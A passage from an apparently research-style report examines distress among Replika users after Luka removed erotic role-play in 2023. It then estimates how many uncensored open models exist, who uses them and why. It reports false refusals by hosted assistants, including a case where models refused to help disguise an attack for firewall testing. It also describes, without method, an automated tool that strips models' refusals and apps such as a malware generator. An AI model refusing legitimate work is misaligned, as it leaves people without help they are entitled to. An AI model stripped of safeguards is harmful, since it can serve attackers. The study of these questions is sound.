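On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka. The Garante said Replika might be breaking European data protection law and posed concrete risks to minors, partly because of the replies it gave them. The app had no way to verify users' ages. The order temporarily restricted Luka's use of personal data from people in Italy and took effect as soon as Luka received it. Some accounts date the order to 3 February, when the Garante published its press release.

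At about the same time, companions began to change the subject whenever users made sexual remarks. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that Luka had given no official notice of the change. The timing suggests that the Italian order may have played a part, but the order covered only data from people in Italy, so it can't by itself explain why Luka changed the app for everyone. Kuyda said Luka made the change because it did not yet know how to make an unfiltered model safe for all its users.

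When Luka announced that erotic role-play was over, some users compared the change to losing a best friend. Vice reports that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. Users then found that some of the role-play seemed to have returned, which added to the confusion.

On 24 March, about seven weeks after the removal, Luka let existing users go back to the earlier version of their companion. Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

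### When a companion seems to become someone else

The main study of the episode is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. It attributes users' grief to identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual even though its name, face and chat history are unchanged.

The idea comes from research on how people judge one another's identity. In one experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants imagined a pill that permanently changed one aspect of someone's mind. They were most likely to say the person had become somebody else if the pill changed morality, followed by personality and then memories. Changes that affect a person's relationships seem to matter especially. If a husband forgets a few holidays, his wife will probably still see him as the same man, but she may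 not if he suddenly stops caring about her.

De Freitas and colleagues compare users' reactions with ambiguous loss, grief for someone who is still present but psychologically absent, such as a partner with dementia. Nobody has died, so there is no funeral or other clear point at which to begin mourning. A companion that goes from affectionate to distant changes in much the same way.

### Forum posts before and after

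To test whether the update caused distress, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika's Reddit forums from January and February 2023. Two language models classified each post as positive or negative and identified its main emotion. The researchers treated 3 February as the date of the update.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
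| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |

The totals and shares in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. Negative posts remained unusually common for nearly a month. Before the update, joy was more common than sadness, anger or disgust. Afterwards, sadness was the most common emotion, at 43 posts a day, though its lead over anger and fear was small enough to be due to chance. Posts mentioning refunds also became more common.

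The researchers checked whether forums simply become gloomier in February by making the same comparison for 2022:

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{2023} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{2022} = 11 - (-1) = 12 \text{ points}$$

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 in 2022, so the season doesn't explain the rise. The reaction was also specific to this update. When Luka released a feature called "Ask Replika" that June, the negative share fell by 4 points.

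This is good evidence that the removal upset people on the forums, but it doesn't show how many of Replika's users were upset. People who are angry or grieving have more reason to post, and the number of posts quadrupled. Some of the rise in negativity may therefore have come from unhappy people who had not posted before, while contented users kept chatting with their companions. Even if Replika had only a million users, the people who posted would be less than 0.4% of them.

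Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) analysed posts written on the same Reddit forums after the removal and found that free users, who had never had access to erotic role-play, also complained of changes in their companions' personalities. Their analysis and Lopez Torres's (2023) interviews with a small group of users both suggest that such changes make people less willing to pay or more likely to want refunds. Neither study compared posts from before and after the update, so De Freitas and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the update was the cause.

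### Mourning and devaluation

In one draft of their paper, De Freitas and colleagues also report a survey of 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the update. They recruited participants through Reddit between 21 April and 2 May 2023. About 88% saw their companion as a partner, and 61% had a yearly subscription.

Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured identity discontinuity with the statement that the user's Replika was not the same one as before the change, and mourning with the statement that the user had mourned the loss of their original Replika. They also measured devaluation, meaning that users thought less of the new version than of the old one.

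People who felt more strongly that their companion had become someone else also reported more distress. For every 10 points of extra agreement with the identity statement, agreement was higher by:

- 6.7 points that they had mourned the original
- 6.4 points that they had asked for a refund or thought of doing so
- 5.3 points that the change had harmed their mental health
- 4.3 points that their earlier conversations had been more valuable.

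These are correlations, so they don't prove that a perceived change of identity caused the mourning. Someone who was already grieving might be more inclined to say their companion was gone. The survey also reminded participants of the removal before asking about it, at a time when the forums were full of complaints. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the users they recruited there may have been especially loyal.

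Participants' written comments are harder to attribute to leading questions, since they answered a general invitation to say anything else about the change. Among comments that two raters coded the same way, 47% described a change of identity and 28% expressed mourning. One user said their companion had been "lobotomized". Another "went to bed crying every night, wondering what was wrong with me".

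The paper also reports that 120 Replika users who imagined losing various things expected to mourn their companion more than anything else except a pet. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing an app as by losing their companion, with both scoring 75 out of 100. They seem to have distinguished between losing something useful and losing someone close to them.

### Experiments with imagined updates

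Experiments can show more directly whether a change in a companion causes these reactions. De Freitas and colleagues recruited users of companion apps through Prolific, an online survey panel, and asked them to imagine that their app had just updated. The researchers assigned the type of update at random, so differences between the groups should come from the update.

In one experiment, 340 people imagined either that nothing had changed or that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some imagined using the free version, and others imagined having paid for a lifetime subscription. Coldness raised expected mourning from 8 to 45 points among those who imagined using the free version and from 16 to 59 among those who imagined subscribing.

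Payment made the reaction to coldness about 6 points stronger, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rejection itself had a much larger effect. However, participants only imagined having paid for a lifetime subscription, which is easier than losing the benefit of a real one, so the experiment may understate how much payment matters.

Two further experiments asked about other updates. The scores run from 0 to 100.

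| Experiment | Imagined update | Companion no longer the same | Mourning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going back | No change | 23 | 16 |
| Going back | Companion turns cold, but the user can restore the old version | 70 | 39 |
| Improvements | No change | 18 | 14 |
| Improvements | Companion understands language and emotion better | 46 | 21 |
| Improvements | Companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them at once | 57 | 40 |

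Users whose companion turned cold were less likely to feel that it had become someone else if they could restore the old version. Even with that option, they were far more upset than if nothing had changed. This suggests that Luka's reversal in March probably helped but may not have undone all the damage.

The last two rows matter most for judging what Replika shows about refusals. Neither update made the companion refuse anything, yet both made it feel less like the original to users. After the second, users expected to mourn about as much as when the companion became cold but they had the option to go back. Refusal is therefore only one of several changes that can upset people attached to a companion.

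The protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 support this, since refusals were not the issue there either. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, and others saw it as a unique companion. Losing the choice of model was a major reason for the protest.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* article in which De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events. Using 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people in total, they found that negative language, talk of loss and wishes to restore the old version increased after both updates. The summary also describes a preprint by Do and colleagues (2026) on 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose on Reddit immediately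 afterwards. Posts can't establish whether anyone had a clinical condition.

### Why a companion's refusal feels different

Users can blame OpenAI's rules when ChatGPT declines to write an erotic scene, but the same refusal can feel like a partner's rejection when it comes from a companion that has professed its love for three years. Replika's scripted replies made this worse because a companion would suddenly change the subject without acknowledging that anything was different. One survey participant wrote that it felt like every abusive relationship they had been in.

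The refusals also removed something that users had paid for. When an assistant refuses one request, subscribers can still use it for everything else, but some Replika users had subscribed mainly for the intimate conversations.

Such a refusal is also harder to get around. When an assistant refuses a request, the user can reword it or paste it into a competitor's app. AI Dungeon's players could even take their old stories to NovelAI. A Replika user could find another app that allowed erotic role-play, but it would offer a new character who shared none of their history. Strongly distressed users may therefore be unlikely to leave, because their attachment makes the rejection painful and a replacement less appealing.

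As with erotic stories, whether refusals of erotic role-play with an adult count as false refusals depends on whether the standard is harm or the provider's policy. Refusals of non-sexual conversations would be clearer cases. giovanh (2023), in *replika your money or your wife*, claims that the filter blocked those too, but this is a personal blog post that relies partly on the general point that filters make mistakes.

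The free users' complaints of changed personalities fit that claim. But shortly before the controversy, Kuyda had described upcoming technical advances in Replika's model. If those advances arrived at about the same time, they could explain some of the difference in personality.

For these reasons, the distress over Replika is weak evidence of how people react when an assistant wrongly refuses a factual question. Unlike Replika users who felt they had lost a partner, a person who can't get an answer about a medicine's side effects may be annoyed or go without useful information.

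### Whether users left

As with Character.AI, angry posts and refund requests don't show how many people left Replika or where they went. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure switching between apps.

In their survey, 81% of participants had restored their original companion once Luka allowed it. This figure can't be used to estimate how many users stayed, because the researchers recruited through Replika's own forums nearly three months after the removal, when people who had left for another app were less likely to see the invitation. Luka's reversal also gave existing users a reason to stay or come back, so even a complete record of departures would show the effect of a seven-week removal rather than a permanent one.

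The Italian case continued long after erotic role-play returned. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025. In its press release, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, it announced a new investigation into how the company trained the model behind the service and noted that a court challenge to the decision was pending.

The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* reports that the Garante confirmed the violations it had alleged in February 2023. By the date of the Garante's first order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. The Garante fined Luka for how it had handled data, not for removing erotic role-play.

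Replika survived the backlash over the removal. In September 2025, Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reported that Replika and Chai had millions of active users. That figure is vague, and it doesn't show how many people left in 2023, since new users could have replaced them.

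## How many uncensored models exist and who uses them

If refusals drive many people from hosted assistants to uncensored models, those models should have many users. Researchers have found thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models for others to download. Their users are harder to count, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. The available figures suggest that the audience is probably growing but is still much smaller than the audience for hosted assistants.

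### Two counts of uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. In a search eight months later, the security company 10a Labs found only 3,471 original models (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Most of the difference comes from compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues include in their total and 10a Labs lists separately. These copies need less memory than the originals, so they can run on an ordinary computer.

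| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| When people published the models | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Candidates examined | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other uncensored models | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

The "other" row for 10a Labs adds 547 blends of several models to the 3,471 originals. Counted this way, the two studies' totals are close, but they don't confirm each other, because the studies cover periods that overlap by only 18 months and define an uncensored model differently.

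Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, including models that nobody trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. The list also includes GPT-Neo, which NovelAI used in 2021. 10a Labs counts a model only if somebody deliberately changed its safety behaviour, which is closer to what people usually mean by "uncensored".

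Both studies began with keyword searches. Lin and colleagues searched for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 well-known models, then added some models from a directory and from existing services. They trained a classifier to label each model using information about related models. For example, a model built from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. They describe the 11,598 models as coming from more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, but the classifier sorted only the 17,104 candidates.

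10a Labs searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific publishers had posted. GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues checked their classifier against their own labels for 2,436 models. It matched about 99% of them, although those labels came from the models' descriptions. They also tested 84 models they counted as uncensored and 22 they counted as censored on 55 harmful prompts. The uncensored models answered without a typical refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the censored models. The label therefore reflects a real difference in behavior, but many of the uncensored models still refuse quite often.

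A third count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), is 8,608 repositories, the pages on which people publish a model's files. That was about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face in September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some models that refuse as often as any other.

All three counts could also be too low, because they rely largely on what publishers write about their models. If someone removes a model's refusals without mentioning it, the model probably won't be counted.

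### Supply and demand

The number of uncensored models has grown quickly. Lin and colleagues found 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies. 10a Labs counted only originals and found about 89 new ones a month from January 2024 to October 2025 and about 338 a month after that.

The jump followed the release of an automated tool that let people without specialist knowledge remove a model's refusals. People used it to make 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share applied to the whole period after the tool's release, people using other methods were still making about 155 a month, more than the earlier monthly total. The tool therefore explains most of the increase but perhaps not all, and the exact split is uncertain because many publishers don't say how they made a model.

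NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports a similar rise in abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

More models don't necessarily mean more users. Altering a model can take only a few minutes, so one enthusiast can publish dozens that few people use. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Compressed copies also raise the count. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged about 1.9.

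Some of the copying responds to demand. The account that has made the most compressed copies lets people request models, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. But a request shows only that at least one person wanted the model, perhaps just to test it once.

Applications are a somewhat better sign of demand, because a developer who builds one has chosen a model for a purpose. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, so the surge in new models can't have started the acceleration.

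10a Labs thinks easier installation was more important. A popular program for running models at home lets users install some uncensored models from its catalogue with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention that program in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. A family of models by Eric Hartford, who defended uncensored models in a 2023 blog post, powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in the catalogue.

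That explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on timing. Developers may have been building more applications of every kind on local models in 2025. To test this, researchers would need to count the applications using ordinary local models over the same months and check whether the number using uncensored models grew faster.

### Why downloads are not people

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000. The average therefore overstates how popular the typical model is.

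Multiplying the average by the number of models gives about 179 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million of these, or 47%. Seven of the ten are versions of Mistral 7B, GPT-Neo or GPT-J, which are all general-purpose models. Many of the people who downloaded them probably wanted a free model to experiment with and didn't care whether it refused.

Download counts don't measure the number of users either. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only check a file without fetching it. If someone copies a whole repository of compressed versions, the site counts each version separately. Sokhansanj adds that a user who rents a new machine for each run may download the model again each time. A single automated system could therefore produce hundreds of downloads.

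Other errors make the download counts too low. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories. Its figures also exclude downloads from other websites, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the models they studied were available on at least one of five other sites.

Comparisons between models are more informative than totals because the same counting rules apply to each model. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads altogether by September 2025, while a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

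*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open models and counted over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, after removing outliers from the older data. Downloads of the uncensored repositories total about 1.4% of that. The two totals cover different periods, and automated downloads may inflate the mainstream total more, since businesses are more likely to build on mainstream models. The share of people who use uncensored models could therefore be higher than 1.4%. Still, uncensored models seem to be a minority choice even among people who download open models.

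Researchers can also look for models that people are running. *Silent Brothers*, a security study by SentinelLABS and the company Censys, scanned the internet over 293 days for computers that ran a popular local-model program and were open to outsiders. The study, published in January (The Hacker News, 2026), found 175,108 of them, mostly running ordinary model families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2. At least 201, or about one in 870, gave their models a standard set of "uncensored" instructions.

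That figure is a lower bound, because the scan covered only instructions that could be read from the computers. It also counted instructions rather than altered models, and an uncensored version of Llama could appear in the results simply as Llama. Most people who run a model at home never open it to the internet, so the scan missed them. The result is useful mainly for showing how widely ordinary local models are used, which is not by itself evidence that people are avoiding refusals.

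### What people build with them

General-purpose chatbots make up 37% of the 1,643 GitHub applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. The rest include applications for coding, role-play and erotic stories. 10a Labs would have found very different proportions if it had searched somewhere other than GitHub, as two sets of figures from Lin and colleagues show.

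| Where researchers looked | Erotic or other adult role-play | Hacking or cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of 11,598 models | 30% | 4% |
| 52 web services that use uncensored models | 71% | 19% |
| 1,643 GitHub applications | 5% | 16% |

GitHub attracts programmers, which helps explain why security tools are common there and role-play is rare. Someone who wants an erotic story has little reason to write an application for it. The figure for web services probably overstates role-play, because Lin and colleagues drew some of the services from two directories that list only adult chatbots. The model descriptions are less tied to one kind of user, but they show what a publisher thought a model was good for rather than what people did with it.

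An application doesn't necessarily have an active community, either. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them or show they like them. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. A group of 109 applications built on one publisher's models has 4,264 of those stars, so the others average fewer than five. Some developers were probably the only users of what they built.

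### Whether a quarter are malicious

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises a user's own documents could at best count as ambiguous. 10a Labs justifies this by arguing that the developers deliberately chose models without safety constraints. But a developer may have picked a model because it was easy to install, and 10a Labs itself attributes much of the growth to easy installation.

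The malicious class is also broad. It covers applications for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include legal erotica. The census contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 entries in that class would be something else.

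Some applications clearly deserve the label, such as one advertised as an advanced malware generator. Others are harder to judge, because people who test their employers' defences also use hacking tools. 10a Labs reports no human check of its classifications, so it is unclear how often its classifier confused legitimate security tools with malicious ones.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure by hand. Two security professionals reviewed 1,045 GitHub repositories and agreed that 229 were applications using uncensored models. They judged 14 of those (6%) malicious and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. The studies used different search terms at different times, so the share may also have changed between them.

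However, their standard was not simply more lenient. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, and one was a chatbot that imitated Hitler. Lin and colleagues count adult role-play and storytelling services as malicious, including AI Dungeon. Many people would object to calling AI Dungeon cybercrime, especially since it still filters sexual content involving minors.

The two percentages therefore depend heavily on what the researchers considered malicious. The 25% may be a fair estimate of the share of GitHub applications that advertise something a hosted assistant would restrict. It doesn't measure how many users want to hurt someone, because a malware generator with no users counts as much as a popular chatbot.

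### Venice.ai and other commercial services

Companies also offer uncensored models on websites, so people can use them without installing anything. These users are easier to count, at least for the companies.

Venice.ai is the most commercially developed example that 10a Labs found. It commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored model based on one of Mistral's, and says the model refuses 2.2% of requests in a censorship test. Other people have since published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use either the model or Venice's API.

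Venice claims that it has over 3.5 million registered users, handles 1.3 trillion tokens a month and first made a profit in early 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July it raised $65 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026).

We can't tell from these figures how many people use uncensored models. Venice offers 144 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it advertises privacy as well as freedom from filters. A customer might use it only to talk to Claude without their conversations being stored on Venice's servers. Registered users also include anyone who signed up once and never returned.

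Few figures for Venice come from outside the company, and they vary in quality. Crypto AI Tracker, an anonymous website, reports that Venice had about 1.3 million registered users and 50,000 daily users in March 2026. It also cites an estimate of 12 million visits that month from Similarweb, a web traffic firm. That is about 390,000 visits a day, or nearly eight for each daily user, so at least one of the figures may be wrong.

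The same site quotes Venice's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, as saying in February that the service processed 45 billion tokens a day. The July claim works out to about 43 billion a day. If these figures are right, the number of accounts has nearly tripled since March, while usage has hardly changed since February.

OpenRouter's data provide a better independent measure, though they cover only part of Venice's business. According to OpenRouter, the free version of Venice's uncensored model processes about 22 million tokens a day, counting both prompts and replies. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in total in late 2025. The free model's traffic is about 1/45,000 of that.

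OpenRouter's *Venice* page lists a larger figure for the uncensored model, 1.38 billion tokens over an unspecified period. Even if that were a single day's use, it would be about 0.14% of the total. Venice's own website probably handles much more of the model's traffic, but developers on OpenRouter, who can choose among hundreds of models, rarely choose this one.

Smaller services are even harder to measure. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that uses uncensored models, had over 14,000 active users according to its Discord page. Lin and colleagues found only 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for it. They treat this as a minimum, because most customers have no reason to announce a purchase. Of the 52 web services in their study, 71% also offered closed models or ones with safeguards, so people who use these services may not be using an uncensored model.

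### Compared with hosted assistants

Ordinary hosted services handle far more traffic. Aubakirova and Midha report that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. That is roughly 200 times what Venice claims for all its models, and it excludes ChatGPT use through OpenAI's website and app. OpenAI's traffic has probably grown since then, which would widen the gap.

Tokens measure audience size imperfectly, because one company's automated system can use more of them than thousands of people chatting. But user counts show the same pattern. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in mid-2024, despite years of complaints about its filter. Venice claims 3.5 million registered accounts, and it must have fewer monthly users than that.

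None of these comparisons includes people who run uncensored models privately. NPR notes that the developers of open-weight models can't see what people ask the models, and that evidence about how people use the altered versions is mostly anecdotal. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available on OpenRouter in October 2025, which suggests that much of the use may happen on people's own machines.

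A survey could measure this hidden use more directly than download counts can. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults for their study of jailbreaking, and researchers could ask a similar sample whether they had used an uncensored model in the past month. If one in 200 had, the sample would include about 16 users, enough for a rough estimate of how common such use is but far too few to show how many had switched because an assistant refused them.

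## Why people choose local and uncensored models

Running a model locally and choosing an uncensored one are separate decisions. Someone can run an ordinary version of Meta's Llama, which still refuses some requests, on a laptop, or use an uncensored model on a website such as Venice.ai. A lawyer who wants to keep client files off other companies' servers needs a local model but usually not an uncensored one, while someone who wants erotica may not care where the model runs.

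Researchers know more about why people run local models than about why people choose uncensored ones. Local users mostly mention privacy, cost, dependable access and the pleasure of tinkering. They mention refusals less often, although some studies gave them little chance to.

### Why people run models on their own computers

*“AI is from the devil.” Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (Zufferey, Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people, 163 of whom said they used a local chatbot. Those 163 selected their reasons for sometimes preferring it to a hosted service.

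| Reason | Also use hosted services (122 people) | Use only a local chatbot (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 59% | 54% |
| Privacy | 50% | 54% |
| Performance | 36% | 44% |
| Price | 33% | 24% |
| Other | 6% | 2% |

When people choose local models for their availability, they probably have offline use partly in mind. Across the 21 countries with the most participants in an initial screening, local use was more common where internet connections were slower (a correlation of −0.62).

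The list had no option for refusals. People who were tired of them could have ticked "other", which only about eight people did, or "performance", or even "availability" if they thought of a service that won't answer as unavailable.

The survey may also include people who don't run a local model. In the screening of 1,993 people, 36% of those who used hosted services said they also had a local chatbot. That is surprisingly high, since local chatbots usually require installing special software, and some participants may have thought an ordinary phone app counted.

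Most local users in the survey still used hosted assistants. Over 70% of those who used both kinds used a hosted service at least once a day, compared with about 42% of people who used only hosted services. People who used both also shared more personal information with hosted services, including details about their mental health. They may be enthusiasts who use AI for many purposes rather than people trying to leave ChatGPT.

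When Zufferey and colleagues asked people an open question about what would make them stop using hosted services, half gave privacy reasons, such as a data leak. But the question came after many others about personal data, which probably prompted people to think about privacy.

Organisations have similar reasons for running their own models, and in two recent examples the aim was control over the model rather than freedom from refusals. *MITRA* (2026) describes an assistant for a physics collaboration with thousands of members. It runs an ordinary Mistral model on the collaboration's own servers, which avoids API fees and keeps unpublished results in-house. *Can AI interview?* (2026) recommends local models to researchers who interview people from sensitive populations, because the researchers keep control of the data and can repeat a study without depending on a company that might change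 its model.

A local model is not always as private as its users think. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) warns that prompts may remain in a computer's memory or in an application's saved data. This doesn't make privacy a less important motive for choosing a local model, because people choose based on how private they believe it is.

### What enthusiasts talk about

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models. They analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and one researcher tagged passages by theme. The table shows the themes that come closest to reasons for using these models.

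| Theme | Tagged passages | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools and learning how models work |
| Cost | 144 | Whether local or hosted models are cheaper |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping code, patient records and conversations private |
| Role-play | 42 | Mostly erotic role-play, for and against |
| Censorship | 34 | Why models shouldn't have restrictions |
| Independence | 28 | Not depending on one company |

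Tinkering is by far the most common reason people choose local and uncensored models. One person had written a program that used a local model to sort their news feed by interest each morning. Another wanted to understand the technology before it threatened their job as a developer.

The passages about cost differ on whether local models save money. One person calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity and would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that a laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to pay for itself.

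Forum members also wanted to control which version of a model they used, and a model on their own computer changes only when they replace it. One member complained that a provider had updated its API without notice and broken their software.

Censorship accounts for about 5% of the 661 passages in the table, and censorship and role-play together for about 11%. These figures count passages rather than users, and one person can supply many passages. The sample may also understate interest in role-play. A program that sorted the forum's posts by topic found 363 about story-writing models, but the sample includes only one of them.

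Members who objected to censorship found hosted models paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to pornography. Others thought restrictions made a model worse at reasoning, so they might choose an uncensored model even if they had never had a request refused.

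Some objections were political. Another 85 passages concerned regulation, and critics saw "safety" as a pretext for large companies to control the technology. Making ChatGPT's refusals better calibrated would not satisfy these critics, because they object to a company deciding what a model may say, even when its decisions are sensible.

Uncensored models were a small part of what the forum's members built. Lee and colleagues selected 79 posts about development, and two of them were about models with "uncensored" in their names.

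### How often refusals appear among complaints

Refusals come up even less often on the discussion pages of popular open models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Only two mentioned content moderation, mainly to complain that it was too strict. By comparison, 85 were about getting permission to download a model, 61 about calling a model from code, 60 about deploying one and 53 about the quality of its output.

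That is 0.3% of threads, whereas about 15% of the frustrations in Awan and colleagues' survey of AI users concerned censorship. The share is probably lower on Hugging Face because people who post on a model's page usually want help getting it to work. If the model refuses too much, they can download an altered copy instead of complaining.

The choice of models may also mean that relevant opinions were missed. Most of the 38 were developers' own releases, so people who preferred altered versions may have been talking elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical. This excluded Perplexity's R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that are censored in China, even though its page is an obvious place to look for opinions about censorship.

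The study is good evidence that refusals are a minor complaint among people trying to use mainstream open models, but weak evidence about people who have already chosen uncensored ones.

### Role-play, price and permissiveness

Role-play looks much more important in usage records. Aubakirova and Midha found that it made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025, with programming second. They suggest that open models suit role-play partly because their content filters are weaker. But they had no data on users' reasons, and they list the dominance of role-play as one of the questions their study leaves open.

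The 52% is a share of tokens, not users. In a long role-play, the software usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so a few devoted users can account for a lot of tokens. The categories are also approximate, because OpenRouter classified a random 0.25% of prompts and replies, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt.

Hosted assistants may allow much of the role-play. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and 15.4% under adult content. The adult share could be an underestimate, because a prompt may open with a page of character description before anything sexual happens. Still, closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025 and about 42% by late autumn, which would be unlikely if nearly all role-players wanted forbidden scenes.

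Price is another explanation. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that role-play made up 80% of DeepSeek's volume on OpenRouter, and attributes this to users who won't pay business prices for entertainment. Open models are usually much cheaper than proprietary ones, and long role-plays use a lot of tokens, so a person who chats with a character every evening has a strong reason to pick an open model, even if the story contains no sex.

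A cheap, permissive model attracts both people who want to save money and people who want fewer restrictions, and token counts can't distinguish between them. OpenRouter could learn more about their motives by comparing how much role-play is adult on open and closed models at similar prices. If permissiveness matters most, that share should be much higher on the open models.

People who want a permissive model may not want an uncensored one. Role-play on open models makes up roughly a sixth of OpenRouter's traffic, while Venice's free uncensored model accounts for almost none of it. Most role-players on OpenRouter therefore seem either to find ordinary open models permissive enough or to care more about writing quality.

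### People who ask for uncensored models

People who want uncensored models sometimes give refusals as the reason. Kagi is a paid search engine whose assistant offers models from several companies. In a thread on its feedback site requesting uncensored models, a user named KagiFeedbackDuder supports the idea and reports getting a refusal a few times a week.

In the user's main example, they wanted to disguise a well-known attack on websites to test whether their employer's firewall would catch it. Every model on Kagi refused except DeepSeek's. The user says any software engineer could have done the job by hand in a few minutes.

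If the account is accurate, the refusals blocked legitimate work. But the models couldn't verify that the firewall belonged to the user's employer, and an attacker might have sent the same request. Another model in the same assistant answered the user, so they didn't need an uncensored one. The user thought they couldn't run a model of that size at home, since $4,000 of hardware could barely handle one about a tenth as large.

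A thread like this shows that some people have this motive and what kind of work can lead to it. It can't show how common the motive is, because people who are content with Kagi's models have little reason to post. It also doesn't show whether anyone who asked for uncensored models went on to use them.

Companies that sell uncensored models have reported more impressive numbers. Muah AI (2024), an erotic role-play service, said in a press release that 85.4% of 25,000 respondents preferred an uncensored version of its models. All the respondents were its own users, who had already chosen a service known for few restrictions.

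In such a poll, a preference held by a small minority of the public can appear to be held by a large majority. Suppose that 5% of people prefer uncensored models and are 100 times as likely as everyone else to join the service. If 10% of them join, so does 0.1% of everyone else. Out of every 100,000 people, the service would then gain 500 users who prefer uncensored models and 95 who don't. About 84% of its users would prefer uncensored models, compared with 5% of the public.

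The survey's details are also doubtful. Muah AI dates the survey to September 2024 and issued the press release on 5 September, which leaves at most five days to collect 25,000 answers. That is more than the number of active users its Discord page has claimed, though the two figures may cover different groups or periods. The release doesn't include the questionnaire or explain how the company chose respondents. It mentions complaints about filters that blocked harmless subjects, but not how many people made them or whether the filters were Muah AI's own.

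### How much demand better-calibrated refusals could remove

A better-calibrated assistant makes fewer false refusals while still refusing what it should. The table shows a rough judgement of how that would affect each motive.

| Motive | Would an ordinary local model be enough? | Would fewer false refusals by hosted assistants reduce demand? |
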